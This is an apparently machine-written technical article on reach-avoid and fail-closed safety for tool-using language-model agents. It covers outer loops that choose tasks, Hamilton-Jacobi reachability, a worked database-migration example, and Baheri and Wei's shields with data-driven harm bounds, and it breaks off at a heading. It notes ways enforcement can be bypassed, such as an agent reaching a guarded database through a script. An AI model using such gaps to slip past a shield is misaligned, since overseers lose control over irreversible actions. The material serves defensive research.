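# Reach-avoid and fail-closed safety for autonomous agents, and the open problem of loops that choose their own tasks

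## Agents, inner and outer loops, and what a safety specification is

Reach-avoid and fail-closed safety are two approaches to keeping an autonomous system from doing lasting harm. A reach-avoid specification requires the system to reach a target without first entering any forbidden state. A fail-closed system refuses or halts whenever it cannot establish that the next step is safe. Both ideas are older than language models and suit a single task with a beginning and an end. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied them to software agents built on language models, some of which now choose their own tasks. A guarantee for one task does not automatically extend to a process that keeps choosing new ones, and how far it can extend is an open problem.

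### The inner loop

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are commands that read a file, run a program, query a database or send a message. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes how an agent takes a goal in plain language, picks a tool call, sees the result and picks again until it is done. This cycle is the inner loop. An episode is one run of the inner loop on one task, from the start to success, failure or a halt.

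The harness is the software that runs the cycle, supplies the tools and returns results to the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that all of them use a variation of one pattern, in which the model reasons, the harness executes an action, and the result goes back to the model. The implementations differed widely in complexity.

In control engineering terms, the model is a feedback controller, and the software around it is the "plant", the thing under control. Baheri and Wei point out two unfamiliar features: nobody can work out the controller's rule by inspecting its internals, and developers replace the controller within months. A safety argument that depends on how one particular model behaves therefore soon goes out of date.

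### The outer loop

In a hypothetical example built from ordinary parts, a small company uses an agent to maintain its software. Every night, a process reads the company's issue tracker, a shared list of bugs and requests, and picks an issue for the agent. One night it finds forty open issues, picks a report that customers in Ireland cannot enter their postcode, and starts the agent on it. The agent opens the code for the address form, edits it, runs a test that fails, reads the output and edits again. When the agent stops, the process runs the full test suite, submits the change for review, and stores a note on where the validation rules are. Then it goes back to the tracker, which now holds two new issues, one of them caused by the agent's change.

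Editing and testing the address form make up the inner loop. Everything else is the outer loop: finding or choosing the task, starting the agent, checking and storing the result, and deciding whether to go on.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. In iteration $i$, the loop observes a feed $F_i$ of candidate work items and admits a subset $W_i \subseteq F_i$. It runs each admitted item as one episode, verifies the outcome, writes to a memory that persists across iterations, and decides whether to continue. The feed matters for safety because it comes from open channels such as issue trackers, message feeds and build output, so anyone who can file an issue can propose work to the agent. The memory matters because a false note stored in one iteration can still misdirect the agent in later ones.

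How much the outer loop has to remember depends on the design. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating coding agents in production, describes an outer loop that keeps a record of issues, a versioned plan, branches, the exact code revision, reviews, test results, deployments and stored evidence. The design rebuilds the agent's context from this record on every run. It also uses the record to decide whether a step is eligible and permitted, and ignores the model's own justification for the step.

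Usage of the term "outer loop" varies. In *openJiuwen* (2026), which describes a system for long coding jobs, the outer loop handles continuation and recovery, and one complete run of the inner loop counts as one round. *Harness Engineering* describes a feature of the agent OpenHands in which a second model evaluates each finished run and then either prompts the agent again or stops. An outer loop of this sort can return to the same task many times without choosing any task itself.

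### Who chooses the task

At the lowest degree of task choice, a human gives each task, such as "fix the postcode bug." The software may retry all night, but it doesn't choose the task. At the next degree, the human gives a goal, such as "keep the list of open bugs short", and the loop finds the tasks. At the highest degree, the loop also sets its own goals. After shortening the list, the maintenance process might attribute half the bugs to an old payment library and set a goal of replacing it, though nobody asked for that.

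Practitioners divide the lower part of this range more finely. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* (2026), a guide from the team behind the coding agent Claude Code, sorts loops into turn-based, goal-based, time-based and proactive ones. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026), a review and survey of open-source projects, explains this order by what the developer gives up. In a turn-based loop, the developer still reviews every turn. The developer hands over the decision to stop in a goal-based loop, the decision to start in a time-based loop, and the prompt in a proactive loop, which is the only type in which the software chooses the task.

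The formal model in *Safety Does Not Compose* belongs to the middle degree. A human supplies the instruction text, a list of permitted capabilities and resources, the work items that count as progress, and limits for each item. The loop chooses only within these constraints.

The clearest vocabulary for the highest degree comes from outside the language-model literature. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mission from its goals. The mission can stay the same while the goals change, and the agent generates many of its goals in response to the situation. The richer the set of goals it can pursue, the greater its autonomy. On this view, there is no sharp line between being given a goal and setting one. An instruction as broad as "keep the customers happy" leaves nearly every decision about what to do to the loop, even if it is formally an assigned goal.

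### Loop engineering

Building outer loops became a named practice in June 2026. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in an interview published on 2 June that he no longer prompted Claude and had loops do it instead. Five days later Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, told developers that they should be "designing loops that prompt your agents". Osmani (2026) named the practice the same day in a blog post, *Loop Engineering*, which defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". He also said he was sceptical and worried about the cost.

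The technique is older than the name. Lulla and colleagues trace it to July 2025, when Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line script that repeatedly starts a coding agent on the same prompt. Each run begins with a fresh context, and progress accumulates in files. Most concrete examples are schedules and event triggers, so some engineers they quote have a point when they dismiss the technique as "a renamed cron job", after the Unix tool that runs commands on a schedule. The difference is that an ordinary cron job runs the same program each time, and what that program does is known beforehand, while what a language model will do is not.

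In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) defines the loop specification that a loop engineer writes as a bounded, reusable document that a human gives to a harness so that the agent can pursue a goal without step-by-step prompting. It specifies a trigger, a goal, an execution phase, a verification step and a stopping rule, and it provides for a memory that persists on disk. Macedo also classified by hand how each of the fifty loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, handled these parts.

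| Part | In the maintenance agent | Share of the fifty loops (Macedo) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nightly schedule, or a new issue | 22% start automatically, 78% by hand |
| Goal | No open bug older than a week | 66% set a goal that a check can decide |
| Execution | Edits on a separate branch, using tested routines | 20% call named, reusable routines |
| Verification | The full test suite passes | 70% rely on deterministic checks or rules |
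| Stopping rule | Stop when done, stuck or out of budget | 74% name their end states |
| Memory | A notes file beside the code | 32% develop persistent memory |

The stopping rule should name the loop's possible end states as well as limit the number of rounds. The end states Macedo asks for are success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. An error or an empty budget must never count as success, because the log would then show no difference between a loop that stopped early and one that finished.

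Macedo's ladder ranks five kinds of verification. The highest is a deterministic check, such as whether a program exits without an error. Next are, in order, rules applied to the text, results from the field (true but slow), a second model's opinion, and a human's approval. Half of the fifty loops used a deterministic check as their main test and a fifth used rules, which together make the 70%. Another 22% relied mainly on a model as judge. The designs are thus better developed for checking that a loop is done than for running it without a person, which requires automatic triggers and durable memory.

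These percentages describe written designs, and Macedo ran none of the loops. One person coded a single catalogue, which is not a random sample. The 70% is the share of documents that call for an objective check. The study does not measure how often such checks catch faults.

Lulla and colleagues searched for loops that actually run. They confirmed an autonomous agent loop in 217 of 36,487 open-source repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 0.59%. Of these, 180 ran on repository events, mostly to review proposed changes automatically. The search targeted automatic triggers, so its results cannot confirm or correct Macedo's figure for loops started by hand. It also could not detect schedules on a developer's own machine. An automatic reviewer does not choose its work, since each proposed change is its next task. The count is therefore weak evidence of whether loops that pick from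 a backlog are common or rare.

### Safety, liveness and actions that nobody can undo

Computer scientists sort the requirements on a running system into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never deletes a customer's records. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the agent fixing the postcode bug. The agent permanently violates the safety property the moment it deletes a customer's records, but no finite wait can show that the liveness property has failed, because the agent might still fix the bug later. Practical requirements therefore usually add a deadline.

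Sifakis makes a similar distinction between invariant goals, which the agent must respect at all times, and transient goals, which it reaches and then sets aside. A car, for example, must avoid collisions throughout the drive but only has to park once. He insists that an agent pursue both kinds of goal together. If its only goal were never to delete a record, it could succeed by doing nothing. If its only goal were to get rid of the postcode bug, it could remove the address form from the website. A reach-avoid specification combines both kinds of goal and sets a time limit for reaching the good outcome.

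In these terms, most of a loop specification describes the good outcome, including what counts as done and how to tell. The safety requirements are guardrails, mainly human approval. Macedo found approval steps in 36% of the fifty loops, mostly where an action was destructive or involved production systems, money or outside parties.

Those are also the places where actions tend to be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects. Baheri and Wei give a deleted database and a wired payment as examples, and Wu and colleagues add an email that has left the organization. Whether an action is irreversible depends on its surroundings as much as on the command. A deleted record, for example, is lost only if there is no backup. The maintenance agent's edits sit on a separate branch, where a developer can discard them. Merging that branch is also reversible, unless the merge triggers a deployment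 that drops a column from the customer database.

Some irreversible actions are legitimate, such as the payments a finance department sends all day. Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether such an action took effect and whether the operator had authorized it, and they count only the unauthorized ones as harm. The set of states to avoid should contain "an unauthorized payment has been made", since an agent forbidden to reach "a payment has been made" could not do the job.

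Irreversible actions also have to be checked earlier. The verification step in a loop specification usually examines the result after the agent has acted. That is early enough to catch a bad edit on a branch, which can be undone, but a payment has to be checked after the agent proposes it and before it is executed.

### Specification, model, guarantee and enforcement

A claim that an agent is "provably safe" can conflate four different things. Baheri and Wei's work is a convenient illustration because it separates them.

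The specification defines what must not happen and over what period. Baheri and Wei specify a set of unsafe states and a limit on the number of steps. The model describes how the environment responds to actions. Theirs reduces the agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer selects, such as whether the agent has write access, and treats each action as moving the system from one combination of facts to another with some probability. The guarantee is an upper bound, computed from the model, on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It is valid at a stated confidence if the assumptions hold. Enforcement is the mechanism that acts while the agent runs. Baheri and Wei use a shield, a filter between the agent and the environment that lets through only the actions permitted in the current state.

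Any of the four can fail even when the other three are sound. The maintenance agent's specification may forbid deleting customer records without a backup but not emailing them to a stranger, and a proof about deletion does not rule that out. The model may include the fact that a backup exists but not whether it is complete, so the agent may delete records that are recoverable according to the model but missing from the backup. A guarantee that holds at 99% confidence can still be false if the data behind it happened to be unrepresentative. The shield may inspect every call to the database tool while the agent reaches the same database through a script.

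The parts also occur separately. A list of blocked commands is enforcement without a computed guarantee, and it may still prevent a good deal of harm, whereas a bound calculated for a shield prevents no harm unless someone installs the shield.

The word "verification" also has two meanings. In loop engineering it means a check on finished work, such as a test suite, while in control theory and formal methods it means a proof that covers every behaviour the model allows. Macedo uses the first meaning in reporting that 70% of loops verify by deterministic checks or rules. Passing a test suite shows only how the code behaved on those tests. Lulla and colleagues quote a practitioner's warning that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", which may not match the gate's purpose.

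An engineer who knows the task can at least try to list the harms, choose the facts that matter, compute the bound and put the filter on the right tools. In the maintenance company, the engineer does this on Monday with the postcode bug in mind, but on Thursday the outer loop picks an issue about refunds, which the engineer did not plan for.

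## The reach-avoid specification and how it is computed

The mathematics of reach-avoid problems comes from differential games, in which two players with opposing goals act on the same moving system. Air traffic was an early application. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an introduction to the field, uses the example of two cruising aircraft, which the US aviation authority requires to stay five miles apart. The analyst treats one aircraft as a player trying to keep that distance and the other as an opponent trying to close it. The second pilot has no such intention, but if the first aircraft can stay clear of the worst opponent, it can stay clear of an ordinary pilot too. The analyst treats wind the same way, because a manoeuvre that is safe in the wind that would disrupt it most is safe in every other wind in the assumed range.

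Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, trace the use of these games for systems with switching modes to papers by Claire Tomlin and John Lygeros from 1996 onwards. Ian Mitchell later contributed many of the numerical methods. Requiring the aircraft to arrive somewhere, as well as to stay safe, made the computation harder. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, write that earlier methods either handled only linear systems or ran into numerical trouble because a term in the equation could jump. Their formulation removes the jumps. They tried it on two aircraft flying in wind, each of which has to pass through a target window, a region of airspace with an assigned time slot, without coming too close to the other.

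### The value of a state

The computation starts from two functions of the system's state $x$. The first, $l(x)$, is zero or negative exactly when $x$ is in the target set. The second, $g(x)$, is positive exactly when $x$ is in the avoid set. Distances make good choices. For an aircraft on its way to a window, $l$ can be the number of miles to the window's edge, counted as negative inside, and $g$ can be five minus the distance in miles to the other aircraft. A made-up flight might look like this at three moments:

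| Moment | $l$ | $g$ | Largest $g$ so far | Larger of $l$ and largest $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −7 | −7 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | −2 | −2 | 12 |
| 3 | −3 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The flight's score is the smallest number in the last column, −2. A negative score means success. At the third moment the aircraft is inside the window, and it has stayed at least seven miles from the other one. The score's absolute value gives the safety margin, two miles. If the separation had dropped to four miles at the second moment, $g$ would have been 1 there and the score would have been 1, which is a failure even though the aircraft still arrived.

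The value of a state is the score that results when the control does its best and the disturbance its worst:

$$V(x,t)=\sup_{\delta}\,\inf_{u}\;\min_{s\in[t,T]}\;\max\Big\{\,l(x(s)),\;\max_{\tau\in[t,s]}g(x(\tau))\Big\}$$

Here $x(s)$ is the state at time $s$ on a run that starts from $x$ at time $t$, $T$ is the deadline, $u$ is the control, and $\delta$ is a rule for choosing the disturbance in response to the control. The rule can depend on the control's values up to the current time, but not on later ones.

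The maximum over $\tau$ is the worst violation score up to time $s$. The maximum of that score and $l$ is zero or less only if both are, which means the system is in the target set at $s$ and has stayed out of the avoid set on the way. The minimum over $s$ requires this to hold for only one moment before the deadline. The control then minimizes the score while the disturbance maximizes it. So $V(x,t)\le 0$ means that the control can bring about a successful run whatever the disturbance does within the model. The states where this holds form the reach-avoid set. Margellos and Lygeros prove the equivalence for a version that slightly favors the control by letting it respond to the disturbance.

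The value function turns the yes-or-no question of whether a run succeeds into a number that changes gradually from one state to the next, which suits numerical methods. The sign is a convention, and many authors reverse it so that positive means success.

The calculation runs backwards from the deadline, where no time is left and $V(x,T)=\max\{l(x),g(x)\}$. If $f(x,u,d)$ is the velocity of the state under control $u$ and disturbance $d$, then the value one small time step $\Delta$ earlier is

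$$V(x,t)\approx\max\Big\{g(x),\;\min\big\{\,l(x),\;\min_u\max_d V(x+f(x,u,d)\,\Delta,\;t+\Delta)\big\}\Big\}$$

The system either counts as having arrived or carries on, whichever gives the lower score, and a violation in the present state spoils both options. As the step shrinks, the rule becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, hence the name Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

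$$\max\Big\{g-V,\;\min\big\{\,l-V,\;\tfrac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_u\max_d\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\big\}\Big\}=0$$

Margellos and Lygeros first solve the simpler problem in which the system must be in the target set at the deadline itself. To allow the system to reach the target at any time before the deadline, they add a control input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the system's speed. An aircraft that reaches its window early can then freeze there until the deadline, so solving the simpler problem also covers early arrivals. Real aircraft can't freeze in midair, but the calculation is still correct.

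The same calculation yields a controller, which picks the minimizing $u$ in each state. Borquez and colleagues note that the guarantee requires this controller only at the boundary of the reach-avoid set. Inside the set, any other controller may fly the aircraft, so a shield built on a value function can let an agent act without intervening most of the time.

### Why avoidance alone is too weak

Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, define both the reach-avoid set and the set of states from which the system can stay out of the unsafe region until the deadline. The two sets differ greatly for any system that can stand still, because standing still is enough to stay safe but not to reach the target.

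Borquez and colleagues simulate both requirements for a spacecraft near a satellite, with obstacles between them. The spacecraft's thrusters run for 60 seconds and then need 300 seconds to cool. In the first simulation, the spacecraft has a controller that does nothing and a filter that only prevents collisions. It drifts, fires its thrusters when an obstacle gets too close, and then continues drifting. In the second, a reach-avoid controller docks it with the satellite within the 780 seconds allowed.

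Adding a target also rules out some starting states. If the craft, starting from some state, can stay safe but cannot dock in time, that state fails a reach-avoid test, although it would pass a test for avoidance alone.

### The version for steps and probabilities

An agent with tools acts in separate steps, and each step can have several outcomes. The version of the reach-avoid problem that fits such an agent replaces the hostile disturbance with a probability for each outcome. Specifying these probabilities takes more knowledge than setting a limit on the disturbance, which is all the game requires.

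Let $R_n(s)$ be the highest achievable probability of reaching the target set from state $s$ within $n$ steps without entering the avoid set first. Then

$$R_n(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the target set}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the avoid set}\\[2pt] \max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_{n-1}(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $R_0(s)=0$ for every state outside the target set. In words, the value of an undecided state is the expected value of the best action with one step fewer to go. Both special sets are absorbing, meaning that a run which enters one of them stays there. High values are now good, because they are probabilities of success. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, define the reach-avoid set with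 a threshold $p$: it contains the states from which the probability of success exceeds $p$.

### A database migration, worked through

Suppose the maintenance agent has to move a customer database to a new format. It starts in state $s_0$, without a backup, and can either migrate at once or back up first. Migrating at once succeeds with probability 0.90 and destroys data with probability 0.10. Backing up moves the agent to state $s_1$ with probability 0.95 and leaves it in $s_0$ with probability 0.05. From $s_1$ it can only migrate, which succeeds with probability 0.97, changes nothing with probability 0.02, and destroys data with probability 0.01, for example because the backup is unreadable.

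With one step left, $s_1$ has value 0.97. In $s_0$, migrating immediately has value 0.90 and backing up has value 0, because no time would remain to migrate. So $R_1(s_0)=0.90$.

With two steps left, the agent can try again from $s_1$ if its first attempt changes nothing, so the value of $s_1$ rises to $0.97+0.02\times0.97=0.9894$. The value of backing up from $s_0$ is now $0.95\times0.97+0.05\times0.90=0.9665$, which is higher than 0.90. With three steps left, the value of backing up is $0.95\times0.9894+0.05\times0.9665=0.988255$.

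| Steps left | Value of $s_1$ | Migrate at once from $s_0$ | Back up first from $s_0$ | Best from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9700 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.9894 | 0.90 | 0.9665 | 0.9665 |
| 3 | 0.9898 | 0.90 | 0.9883 | 0.9883 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the agent needs at least two steps for $s_0$ to be in the reach-avoid set. With a threshold of 0.98, it needs at least three.

In the plan behind the last row, the agent tries to back up the database, and tries again if that fails. If the second backup also fails, only one step remains, and the agent migrates without a backup, accepting a 10% chance of destroying the data. The recursion produces this plan because it assigns zero to every outcome except success. Running out of time with the data intact scores the same as destroying the database, so attempting the migration on the last step can only raise the expected score. Most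 database owners would consider losing the data worse than not finishing the migration.

### The worst-case probability of loss

A second recursion deals with harm alone. Let $W_n(s)$ be the highest probability of entering the avoid set within $n$ steps that any sequence of permitted actions can produce:

$$W_n(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the avoid set}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the target set}\\[2pt] \max_{a\in A(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{n-1}(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

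Here $A(s)$ is the set of actions that the shield permits in $s$, and $W_0(s)=0$ outside the avoid set. The maximum now represents the worst choices the shield permits, rather than a competent agent choosing well as in $R_n$. The resulting bound covers every controller restricted to the permitted actions, so it still holds after developers replace the model.

If the shield permits both actions in $s_0$, the worst the agent can do is migrate at once, and $W_n(s_0)=0.10$ for any number of steps. If the shield instead forbids migration without a backup, the worst-case loss from $s_1$ is 0.01 with one step left and $0.01+0.02\times0.01=0.0102$ with two. From $s_0$, it is zero with one step left, because the agent can only make a backup, and $0.95\times0.01=0.0095$ with two. With three steps left, it is $0.95\times0.0102+0.05\times0.0095=0.010165$, about a tenth of the 0.10 loss when both actions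 are permitted.

The ban lowers the best success probability, and lowers it more when the deadline is tighter. With three steps, the probability falls from 0.9883 to 0.9860. With two steps it falls from 0.9665 to 0.9215, and with one step it falls to zero.

The two recursions also need to be read separately, because subtracting the success probability from one would overstate the harm. Under the ban, the chance of not succeeding in three steps is about 0.0140, of which 0.0102 is destroyed data and 0.0038 is harmless delay. Nor does a small $W_n$ mean that the agent will get anything done. These figures are exact only because the example stipulates its probabilities. For a real agent, someone has to estimate those probabilities, for instance from logs of past runs.

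### What the deadline leaves out

Both recursions cover only $n$ steps, and Choi and colleagues caution that the continuous version likewise guarantees safety only up to its horizon. This limit matters little in the migration example. With unlimited time, the worst-case loss under the ban rises only to $1/98$, or about 0.010204, because nearly every attempt from $s_1$ ends the run. It would matter more if the shield also permitted a "test" in $s_1$ that destroys data with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that kept testing would have a 1% chance of destroying data after one step and about a 63% chance after a hundred. The three-step bound would be correct but would not show this increase.

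The analysis also stops once a run enters the target set, so the run counts as a success even if it reaches an unsafe state a minute later. For example, the agent may finish the migration but leave the database in a state where the next scheduled job will overwrite half the tables.

Choi and colleagues give two remedies. The first is to extend the horizon of the pure avoidance problem until the safe set stops shrinking. From any state in the resulting set, the control can keep the system safe forever, although the mathematics requires an extra discount factor. The second is to keep the deadline and choose a target set where the system can stay safe indefinitely once it arrives. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, build on this second idea. They assume a target region with a known controller that keeps the system safe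 from there on, and compute the states from which the system can reach it. For the database, such a target might be "the new copy works and the old one is still intact", which is a better target than "the migration has finished".

### Switching modes and the cost of a grid

A jumping robot switches suddenly between two modes of continuous motion, with one set of equations on the ground and another in the air. Borquez and colleagues extend the reach-avoid calculation to such hybrid systems by giving each mode its own value function. At every time step, the algorithm updates each mode as before, then compares the value of staying in that mode with the value of each available switch and keeps the lowest. If the state has left the range in which the current mode is valid, the system must switch. A switch may also reset part of the state. Such jumps are normal for software agents, since gaining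 write access, for example, immediately changes what every later command can do.

They tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to pass weave poles, a slope, a low overhang and a slippery patch. The planner's model described the robot by four numbers: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The grid had 70 × 70 × 40 × 5 points, or 980,000 in total, and computing the values for a 90-second horizon took about seven hours on an ordinary processor. Looking up an action afterwards took about a millisecond.

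The model describes a robot with twelve joints using only four numbers, so it leaves out a great deal. To account for the mismatch, it includes a disturbance of up to half a metre per second, a limit based on empirical estimates. The guarantee holds for the real robot only as long as the mismatch stays within that limit.

The simplification was necessary because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With a hundred points per variable, four variables need a hundred million grid points and eight need ten thousand trillion. Hoshino and Nakahira put the usual limit at four or five variables. Special structure can raise that limit, and Bansal and colleagues review methods that split a large problem into small ones, as well as faster formulas for linear systems. Software states made of yes-or-no facts need no grid, but their number also grows exponentially.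 Twenty facts give about a million combinations and forty give about a trillion, so an engineer computing a table has to keep the list of facts short.

### Learned values and what they guarantee

Reinforcement learning needs no grid, because a program runs many trials and adjusts a neural network to estimate the value of the states it meets. According to Li and colleagues, an early reach-avoid version by Hsu and colleagues assumed no disturbance. Li and colleagues add a second network that learns to produce the worst disturbance while the first learns to control. They prove that the underlying iteration converges to the largest reach-avoid set. But a neural network only approximates that iteration, and they acknowledge that learned controllers and filters often have a failure rate above zero.

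Their remedy is to check the network's proposals with a separate calculation. Before the system acts, the learned policy generates a route to the target region. An optimization program then computes a tube around the route that contains every path the assumed disturbances could cause, and the filter uses this tube to screen out actions that could end in the unsafe region. The guarantee now depends on the check and on the assumed limits of the disturbance. If the network is poorly trained, the filter rejects more actions than necessary, which is much better than allowing unsafe ones. The evidence that this works in practice is thin, because they demonstrate it on a single numerical example.

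To compute reach-avoid probabilities with reinforcement learning, Hoshino and Nakahira first had to restate the problem, because standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards and a reach-avoid probability is not a sum. They include the remaining time in the state, make the target and avoid sets absorbing, and give a reward of 1 if the system is in the target set when time runs out. The expected reward then equals the reach-avoid probability.

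They combine this with physics-informed learning, which trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled points. Their first experiment shows that the remaining mismatch, called the residual, is a poor check on the quality of the solution. The task was to push a randomly drifting point past a line, a problem with a known exact solution. Across ten random seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning found a good policy every time but estimated the values less accurately. Purely physics-informed training failed in six of the ten runs, and the residuals in the failed runs were no larger than in the successful ones. The failed networks had learned nearly trivial functions that fit the equation at the sampled points but gave the wrong probabilities. Starting with trial runs and phasing in the equation later worked in all ten.

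The second experiment involved a car holding a controlled drift, described by eight variables, including the remaining time. Measured against simulated runs, the combined method had a mean squared error of 0.0586, compared with 0.0657 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed horizon. The combined method's root-mean-square error was therefore about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that may be noise in the simulations, but even half that error would be larger than the difference between 0.90 and 0.988 in the migration example.

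Hoshino and Nakahira prove that the learned value can exceed the true optimum by at most the mismatch at the boundary plus a constant times the mismatch inside. But they show only that such a constant exists, and the proof assumes smoothness conditions. The bound also uses the average mismatch over the whole domain, whereas training measures it at samples. The six failed runs are a reason not to treat a small training loss as a safety certificate.

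Choi and colleagues keep the guarantee while using data instead of a model. They start from recorded trajectories and a known limit on how fast the system's velocity can change between neighbouring states. For each state, they assume the worst velocity consistent with the records and that limit. The safe set they compute is always contained in the true one, so missing data can shrink it but cannot add unsafe states. The method still requires a grid, and the guarantee no longer holds if the limit is set too low.

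### Combined tasks

Real assignments often join several requirements, and the value of the whole is not simply a combination of the values of the parts. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A point on a line starts at −2. The control can push it right at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance can push it either way at up to 1. The first task is to be between −1 and 1 at some moment during the next four seconds. The second is to be below 1 when the four seconds end. If the disturbance always pushes left, the control can at best hold the point at −2, so the first task fails. If the disturbance always pushes right, the point ends at 2 or beyond, so the second fails. The control therefore can't guarantee either task alone, but it is certain to achieve at least one of them, because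 a point that starts at −2 and ends at 1 or above must have crossed the interval between −1 and 1.

Anyone who computed the two values separately and took the better one would wrongly conclude that the combined task can't be achieved. With "and" in place of "or", the error is dangerous because computing the values separately can make an impossible task look achievable. For example, an agent may have time for either of two migrations but not both.

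Hirsch and colleagues therefore define a generalized reach-avoid task, in which the system must either reach the target by the deadline or be in a separate terminal set at the deadline, and must respect the constraints until then. One equation covers this task and five standard tasks that earlier work had treated separately. The terminal set also makes it possible to add a later task, by using that task's value function as the terminal condition of the earlier one. The result is exact, but the calculation runs backwards, so it needs the later task's specification before the earlier task begins. An outer loop that chooses its tasks from issues it has not yet read cannot supply that specification.

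## A reach-avoid bound for a tool-using agent

The probabilities in the migration example were assumed. Nobody knows them for a real agent, but agents keep logs of what they did and what happened next. Baheri and Wei use such logs to compute an upper bound on the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during one episode of at most $T$ tool calls.

### From a transcript to a table

In Baheri and Wei's simulated file system, the transcript is represented by four yes-or-no facts, or predicates: whether the agent is in the protected production directory, whether it has permission to write, whether it has obtained confirmation for its change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. Together they give 16 possible states.

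The tool calls are also reduced to a short list. In the file system, the agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send, or call HALT, which ends the episode and hands control to a human. Sixteen states and six actions make 96 state-action pairs. The shield is a table that marks each pair as permitted or forbidden, and it always permits HALT.

Any difference that matters for safety has to appear in this table. For example, deleting a temporary file and deleting the customer database are both calls to "delete". To treat them differently, the engineer must either define two kinds of deletion or include a fact that distinguishes the two situations.

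### The four assumptions

The most demanding assumption is the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current facts and the chosen action. The model may use the whole transcript to choose the action, but given the current facts and that action, the rest of the transcript must not help predict the next state. The assumption fails if, for example, a migration is more likely to destroy data when the disk is nearly full and the facts don't include disk space.

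The next two assumptions concern how an episode ends. The first is that harm is absorbing, so nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it. The second is that HALT is available in every state where harm has not occurred and leads immediately to a harmless state, though stopping halfway through a change is not obviously harmless.

Finally, the environment must respond to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it. A file system meets this condition if the table records every argument that matters. The condition fails if a human colleague approves requests more readily from a model with a good reputation.

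### Learning the environment from logs

The logs show how often each next state followed each pair of state and action. But the agent that produced them chose its actions based on earlier results. If it gave up on a tool after the first failure, a tool that failed immediately has one entry, while an equally unreliable tool that happened to work at first has many. The number of observations then depends on the results, whereas standard confidence formulas assume it was fixed in advance.

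Baheri and Wei solve this by fixing a sample budget $n_0(s,a)$ for each pair before anyone looks at the logs. The estimate uses exactly the first $n_0$ outcomes and discards the rest. If the logs contain fewer, the method ignores those outcomes and treats every distribution over the possible outcomes as plausible. The engineer has to supply the list of possible outcomes, and the bound is invalid if the list omits one. Extra outcomes on the list only loosen the bound.

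Around the observed frequencies the method draws a confidence set. It contains every distribution over the listed outcomes whose $L_1$ distance from the observed one, meaning the sum of the absolute differences, is at most

$$\beta_{s,a}=\sqrt{\frac{2L_{s,a}}{n_0(s,a)}},\qquad L_{s,a}=\ln\frac{R}{\delta}+\ln\big(2^{k_{s,a}}-2\big)$$

Here $k_{s,a}$ is the number of possible outcomes, $R$ is the number of pairs whose outcome is uncertain, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error from unrepresentative logs. Dividing $\delta$ among the $R$ pairs ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every confidence set contains its true distribution.

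The bound then comes from the worst-case recursion of the previous section, with a second maximum over the distributions that the data cannot rule out:

$$\bar V_n(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\;\max_{q\in C_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{n-1}(s')$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of permitted actions and $C_{s,a}$ is the confidence set. The value is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. The inner maximum is easy to compute. Moving an amount of probability from one outcome to another changes the $L_1$ distance by twice that amount, so the worst distribution moves up to $\beta_{s,a}/2$ from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous one.

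The database migration shows how much this loosens the bound. Suppose the shield forbids migrating without a backup, each of the three uncertain pairs has 1,000 observations, and the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. With $\delta=0.05$, the radius for migrating with a backup, which has three possible outcomes, is 0.1085. The calculation can therefore move 0.054 of probability from success to destroyed data, which raises the risk of one attempt from 0.010 to 0.064. Over three steps, the certified risk from the start is 0.066, compared with an exact value of 0.010. With 100,000 observations per pair, the certified risk falls to 0.016. If the migration pair is one observation short of its budget, the bound is still valid but rises to almost 1, which makes it useless.

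The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it to one in ten thousand for that one pair would take nearly 300 million observations. The method is therefore much better at distinguishing actions that can lead to harm from those that cannot than at certifying that a dangerous action very rarely causes harm.

### Why the language model can be replaced

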